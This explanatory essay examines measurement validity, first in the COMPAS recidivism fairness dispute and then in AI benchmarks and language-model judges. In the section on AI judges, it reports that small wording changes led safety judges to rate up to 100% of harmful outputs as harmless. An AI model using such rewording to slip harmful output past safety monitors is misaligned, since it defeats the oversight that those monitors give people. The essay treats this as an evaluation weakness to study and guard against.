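The result for race is hard to interpret because 93% of the people in the data were white. Predicting a 93% chance of being white for everyone gives an average log loss (a penalty for wrong predictions, heavier for confident ones) of about 0.25, while predicting a 50% chance of above-median grades for everyone gives 0.69. So even a score that contained no information about race would seem to predict race better than grades. This model's scores did correlate with race, at 0.39, but the test would probably have given the same result if they hadn't. The test also doesn't check whether the outcome treated as acceptable really is acceptable,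 so a tester who accepted cost as a measure of need would have learned little about the health software.

### Arrest in place of offence

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that hospitals could measure patients' needs in detail with enough effort, but nobody can observe all the crimes that people commit. These unobserved crimes make it much harder to test COMPAS, a tool from Northpointe that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS counts a person as having reoffended if police arrest them for a new misdemeanour or felony within two years.

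Jacobs and Wallach object that this ignores false arrests and crimes that lead to no arrest. They say that COMPAS therefore "encodes and exacerbates racist policing practices", and that this led to the racial disparities journalists found in its scores. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) reports these disparities among defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

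These figures can't show that arrests misrepresent offending, because ProPublica also counted a new arrest as reoffending. Testing arrests as a proxy for offending requires data on both.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, used police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white. The share that led to an arrest was generally higher when the offender was white:

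| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the gap for assault and robbery came from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Within individual states, the gap averaged 6 percentage points for both kinds of assault, 11 for robbery, and about 2 for murder and rape.

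Suppose two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 50% chance of committing one more simple assault. At these rates, the person in Memphis has a 13% chance of rearrest and the person in Nashville has a 27% chance. A tool that predicts rearrest accurately should give the person in Nashville about twice the risk, although both are equally likely to offend.

For assault and robbery, arrests seem to understate offending more for Black people than for white people, the opposite of what Jacobs and Wallach's claim implies. Their claim fits drug and traffic offences better. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for these offences, because police go looking for such offences. The main COMPAS score covers misdemeanours and felonies of every kind, so it mixes offences for which arrests are a biased proxy in different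 directions.

Racism may still explain the low arrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, and that a history of over-policing may have made Black communities less willing to cooperate with them. Their data include only crimes known to the police, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes. The data probably also include some arrests of the wrong person. The effect of race changed in size and even direction depending on which incidents the researchers analysed, so they draw no causal conclusion from it.

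Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that rearrest data magnify racial disparities and that models like COMPAS worsen them. They conclude that making such a model fairer need not make it less accurate about actual risk, even if it predicts rearrest less accurately. They are right that accuracy on a biased proxy is a poor measure of what is lost by making a model fairer, but their conclusion depends on the direction of the bias. They say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. For violent crime, however, Fogliato and colleagues cite victim surveys in which the racial make-up of offenders roughly matches that of people arrested. Where arrests understate Black offending, lowering Black defendants' scores would move them further from the true risk.

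Adding information to a model can make its score better at predicting the proxy but worse at predicting the construct, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. This happens when, with the model's other inputs held fixed, the new information is correlated positively with one and negatively with the other. They argue that a defendant's neighbourhood may be an example, because it partly reflects where police patrol.

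### Two ideas of a fair score

Northpointe answered ProPublica by pointing to a different statistic. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk, roughly the same share of each race went on to be rearrested: 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness between groups:

- *Predictive parity* requires that a high-risk rating be right equally often in each group.
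- *Error-rate balance* requires that each group have the same false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags) and the same false negative rate (the share of reoffenders whom it misses).

An invented example shows how measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second reoffend. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. But it also wrongly flags 40% of the people in the first group who don't reoffend, compared with 10% in the second.

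| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general equation:

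$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, or share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. For group A, the equation gives $1 \times \frac{2}{3} \times 0.6 = 0.4$, and for group B, $\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{2}{3} \times 0.6 = 0.1$. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but $p$ differs, FPR must differ too, unless the tool makes no false positives or flags no reoffenders. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on FPR and FNR.

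Satisfying one definition of fairness means giving up something else. To cut group A's false positive rate to 10% while keeping 60% of that group's flags correct, the tool could flag only seven or eight of its 50 reoffenders. Raising group B's rate to 40% instead would leave only 27% of that group's flags correct if the tool still flagged 12 reoffenders there.

Jacobs and Wallach use this dispute to support their second main argument, that fairness is an essentially contested construct. Predictive parity reflects the idea that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Error-rate balance reflects the idea that the tool's mistakes should not fall more heavily on one group. In their view, no mathematical result can show which idea is right, because the choice is about values. Arguing about that choice in equations also excludes the defendants and communities it affects.

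This is mostly convincing, but part of the dispute is about measurement. Some of ProPublica's critics argue that a gap in false positive rates is not a good sign of bias, because the rates depend on how common reoffending is in each group. Two people could agree that bias means treating equally risky defendants differently and still disagree about whether such a gap is evidence of it.

The base rates may also be wrong. Suppose that 50 people reoffend in each group, but police arrest all 50 in group A and only 20 in group B. The records would show the same base rates as in the example above, and the two definitions would seem to conflict because of a difference in policing, not in behaviour. Chouldechova warns that nobody observes reoffending, the outcome of interest. In 2015, police in the United States solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. So people need to examine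 arrests as a proxy for reoffending before they argue over which fairness statistic to equalize.

Jacobs and Wallach make a similar argument about individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, whereas group fairness requires it across groups. A court could equalize false positive rates by setting a higher threshold for group A, but then two defendants with the same score could be treated differently. How much this matters again depends on people's values. Individual fairness also requires deciding who counts as similar, and people disagree about that too.

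Jacobs and Wallach ask only that people argue openly about conflicts of values, and offer no procedure for settling them. Being explicit about how a court will use the score can at least narrow the disagreement. Chouldechova points out that some risk tools direct people towards support instead of punishment. When a high score leads to help, a false positive does little harm, and missing someone is the more serious mistake. A false positive does more harm when a high score leads to jail, because an innocent person can lose their freedom.

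## From fairness to the evaluation of AI models

The scores in Jacobs and Wallach's examples describe teachers, patients and defendants, whereas the scores in tests of AI models describe the models themselves. Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are sets of test items with a scoring rule, and report the results as evidence of "reasoning", "bias" or "safety". Nobody can observe these properties directly either. Jacobs and Wallach's later papers call such abstractions "concepts" instead of "constructs".

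By 2021, critics had begun to apply this thinking to language models. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, including Wallach, examined benchmarks for stereotyping, among them StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and found it unclear what they measured. Wallach, Desai and colleagues explain in *Position* (2025) that both benchmarks start from a broad definition of a stereotype and rely on crowdworkers to interpret it. Workers could disagree, for example, about whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype. Also in 2021, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues criticized benchmarks of general ability. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka's summary in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026), Raji and colleagues argued that a benchmark can faithfully represent only a well-specified task, which many general language benchmarks arguably don't have.

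### Four levels between an idea and a number

Wallach and 19 coauthors, with Jacobs listed last, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of a kind social scientists already know. They take their seven tests of validity from the 2021 paper. Their main addition, a framework with four levels, comes from a 2001 article by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. Their running example is a team that wants to know how much demeaning text about social groups an AI system produces.

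| Level | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the term | All social groups and all senses of "demeaning" |
| Systematized concept | One explicit definition, tied to things people can observe | Counts of listed language patterns aimed at chosen groups |
| Measurement instruments | The procedures that produce the numbers | Annotators, their guidelines and a rule for adding up |
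| Measurements | The numbers | A total for each output |

To get from the first level to the second, the team might choose three groups: women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. A dictionary-style definition of demeaning text would still be too loose, so the team turns to research in fields such as sociolinguistics for patterns that make text demeaning. These include equating a group with animals, objects or a disease. If $n_k$ is the number of times pattern $k$ occurs in an output, the output's score is

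$$D = \sum_k n_k$$

An output that twice compares older workers to worn-out machines and once calls disabled people a disease would score 3. Adding the counts is a substantive choice, because it scores three mild remarks as worse than two vicious ones.

The team decides how to count only after that. It could hire sociolinguists, who know the patterns; members of the groups, who know how such remarks come across; or crowdworkers, who cost less but need more training.

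In 2021, Jacobs and Wallach already asked modellers to say which understanding of a contested construct they were using, but their framework had no separate step for writing it down in full. Critics often had to work it out from the formula. With a systematized concept, people who can't read the code can object to the definition before anyone builds the instrument. They might notice that the list of patterns omits slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". Such omissions are faults in the definition, whereas a bug that leaves a listed pattern out of the total is a fault in the instrument.

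The extra level also makes disagreements between measures easier to interpret. If the annotators' counts differ from those of a classifier trained to find the same patterns, at least one instrument must be wrong, because both use the same definition. If the classifier used a different definition, the gap could come from the definitions, the instruments or both. A written definition would likewise have helped in the dispute over teachers, by showing whether principals' assessments and value-added models were meant to measure the same thing.

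Wallach and colleagues also require the definition to specify whether the concept causes the observable evidence or consists of it, a requirement absent from the 2021 paper. The four levels do not cover the choice of which outputs to measure, which Wallach and colleagues treat separately. This choice matters because a system that does not demean anyone when asked for recipes may do so when asked about immigration.

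### What benchmark papers report

Most makers of benchmarks do part of this work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The team started with 46,114 articles, narrowed them by keyword and with an AI model, and had 29 experts examine those that remained. The paper does not cite Jacobs and Wallach. Its account of construct validity goes back to Cronbach and Meehl, and it also uses Raji and colleagues' work on benchmarks.

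They found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned a contested concept, such as "harmlessness". So only about two in five articles defined something with a widely agreed meaning. Just over half, 53.4%, offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, a generous count that includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

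These percentages depend on judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only what authors wrote about validity, so a benchmark whose paper has no validity section could still be a good measure.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined the benchmark scores themselves. Jacobs and Wallach are co-authors, but the study builds on their 2025 framework and a 1959 method by the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, not directly on the 2021 paper. Campbell and Fiske measured several traits by several methods and compared the correlations. If scores for different traits measured by the same method correlate more strongly than scores for the same trait measured by different methods, the scores reflect the method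 too much.

The team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. Few if any benchmarks have been properly validated, so the team could not test convergent validity in the usual way, by comparing each benchmark with one already known to be valid. Instead, they gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label, such as "reasoning" or "bias", and checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models similarly.

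They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ models without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here is an invented example with five models:

| Model | Bias test 1 | Bias test 2 | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 |

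The squared rank differences between the two bias tests add up to 14, so their rank correlation is $1 - 84/120 = 0.3$. For bias test 1 and the reasoning test, the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. Despite its name, bias test 1 ranks these models much as the reasoning test does.

Desai and colleagues excluded eight benchmarks before the main analysis. The best model scored barely higher than the median model on four of them. The other four ranked three models differently from an earlier study, apparently because they rewarded models for following an answer format. The instructions for one of these required a one-word reply, although 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers. Forty-seven of the models scored zero on all 52.

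Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal (declining harmful requests), safety detection and bias, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. A developer could therefore make a model look better or worse on "bias" by choosing a different benchmark.

Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. The team checked this on individual questions with a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $b$:

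$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this model once with a single ability per AI model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two versions predicted held-out answers, using AUC, the probability that a version ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Separate abilities raised AUC by an average of 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, 0.002 for two knowledge benchmarks and 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. The gain was thus no larger for the mixed pairs than for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. For refusal and over-refusal (declining harmless requests), the gain was 0.062, which suggests that over-refusal benchmarks catch a failure that refusal benchmarks miss, as researchers designed them to do.

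### Format, and the case of BBQ

The way a benchmark scores answers also affected the rankings. The team compared benchmarks for three concepts (reasoning, comprehension and refusal) that used three scoring formats (multiple choice, exact matching of free text, and a language model as judge). A shared format predicted similar rankings more strongly (coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept (0.138). When the team distinguished only between language-model judges and the other two formats, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

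This second result may overstate the role of format. Most of the judge-scored benchmarks in this group probably measure refusal, which would make format and concept hard to separate. A refusal benchmark with multiple-choice answers is a less ambiguous case. Its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of judge-scored refusal benchmarks. Bias benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Scores for gender bias and racial bias from one benchmark agreed more closely than scores for gender bias from two different benchmarks.

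BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, is the most consequential case because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that it can't be determined from the text. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just reason badly. To compare these explanations, Desai and colleagues took BBQ accuracy's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), which is modest compared with 0.6 in the invented example above.

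The team had a reason to test whether BBQ scores reflect reasoning, because an earlier study had linked the two. Their other example, DecodingTrust-Fair, is weaker evidence. Its scores correlated more with knowledge than with bias, by 0.14, but the team chose that hypothesis after seeing the same correlations they then used to test it. Some labels do hold up under this method, since an over-refusal benchmark fitted its own label far better than any capability label they tried.

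### General ability and model size

The study's main limit, which Desai and colleagues acknowledge, is that it does not remove the effect of general ability. If general ability accounted for 80% of the variation in both reasoning scores and knowledge scores, and the rest were unrelated, the two would correlate at 0.8 even though each contained something distinct. The results therefore show that these benchmarks don't separate reasoning from knowledge in these models, not that the two are the same.

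Low agreement between benchmarks is also ambiguous, because some safety concepts may be composites, like the Apgar score, whose parts need not correlate. Two bias benchmarks could disagree even if each measures a different part of bias well. The labels were also broad, because benchmark authors often said too little about what they meant. The findings still held when the team analysed older and newer models separately.

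Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to deal with general ability by including model size. Kearns cites Jacobs and Wallach on why accurate measurement matters for fairness and governance, but takes the statistics from factor analysis and from research on how performance grows with size. In the model, each capability $f_k$ depends partly on the number of parameters $n$ (the values a model learns in training):

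$$f_k = w_k \log n + u_k$$

The weight $w_k$ gives the effect of size, and $u_k$ is whatever size doesn't explain. The capabilities then produce the benchmark scores, with some measurement error.

Kearns ran an ordinary factor analysis on 4,395 models and 19 subtasks and found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the factors explained. In the new statistical model, which includes model size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size. But the new model also rescaled the scores, and rescaling them without including size gave almost the same split of 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have disappeared because of the rescaling, not the treatment of size.

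The new model predicted performance on unseen subtasks with a lower average error than the main alternative, 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.64$). All the subtasks came from one multiple-choice suite, and none concerned safety. The work is a useful start on measuring capabilities separately from model size, but it doesn't support Kearns's description of the results as "construct valid capability estimates".

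### When a model does the grading

Jacobs and Wallach leave out agreement between raters. That choice is harder to defend for AI evaluation, where many scores are ratings. Of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used a language model as a judge at least in part, and 13.0% used human ratings.

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) apply the tests from "Measurement and Fairness" (2021), by name, to AI judges. Early studies justified AI judges by showing that their scores correlated with human ratings. This argument from convergent validity requires the human ratings to be valid themselves, but researchers have often collected them with vague criteria and instructions.

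Later studies have validated AI judges against the human ratings in SummEval, a benchmark of text summaries, without giving the judges the same task as the human annotators. The annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. The later studies asked the judges to rate summaries from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or to choose between two. One study wrote its own definition of fluency, and another gave none. A correlation between the human and AI ratings may show that people and models agree about something, but not that it is fluency as the benchmark defined it.

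High agreement can also hide a real dispute. Suppose 60 of 100 people call a post hateful and 40 don't. A judge that says "hateful" every time is consistent and matches the majority, but its output omits the view of the other 40. This omission matters little if the 40 misread the instructions, but if they understand hate speech differently, their disagreement is information about a contested concept. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that language models tend to agree with one another more than people do, which makes the omission easy to overlook.

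AI judges may also agree because they share a bias, just as two measures of teachers can correlate because both are affected by the students' backgrounds. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour longer answers and answers from models in their own family. In one study they describe, small changes to the wording led safety judges to classify up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless. An evaluation that relies on AI judges should therefore check separately whether a judge repeats its own verdicts, whether different judges agree, whether people agree with one another, and whether any of them apply the intended definition.

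### Objections to the social-science approach

Wallach and colleagues answer several objections they have heard in conversation, including that current tests are flawed but "kind of work" and everyone uses them. They reply that this is no longer enough now that people use these systems in so many settings, and that a shared framework would make results easier to compare. The later correlations strengthen this reply for safety benchmarks. They support it less when someone only wants a rough idea of which model is more capable, since capability benchmarks mostly rank models similarly.

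Another objection is that AI evaluation isn't social science. Wallach and colleagues reply that people use these systems for subjective, human tasks, so many of the concepts being evaluated involve people and society. They don't propose giving models tests designed for humans. Their reply is convincing for demeaning text but less so for their example of regurgitation, where a model reproduces its training data. Someone must decide whether a match must be 30 tokens (short pieces of text) or 50 to count. That decision requires a clear definition and may matter to lawyers, but it's not obvious that a sociologist would make it better than an engineer.

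A more limited defence of benchmarks is that they only need to rank models. Freiesleben and Zezulka make this case using ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs. They draw on Kane's approach to validity and do not cite Jacobs and Wallach. When other researchers rebuilt ImageNet with new images, models scored about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Rankings also carried over to several other image datasets. So ImageNet scores support the claim that one model classifies images better than another, but they don't reliably predict how often either will make mistakes elsewhere.

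This defence works for language models only where different benchmarks produce similar rankings. Desai and colleagues compared rankings, and their results suggest that the defence can work for broad capability, but the rankings conflicted on many safety concepts. Even a stable ranking can show a hospital only which of two models refuses dangerous requests more reliably, not whether the better one is reliable enough to use.
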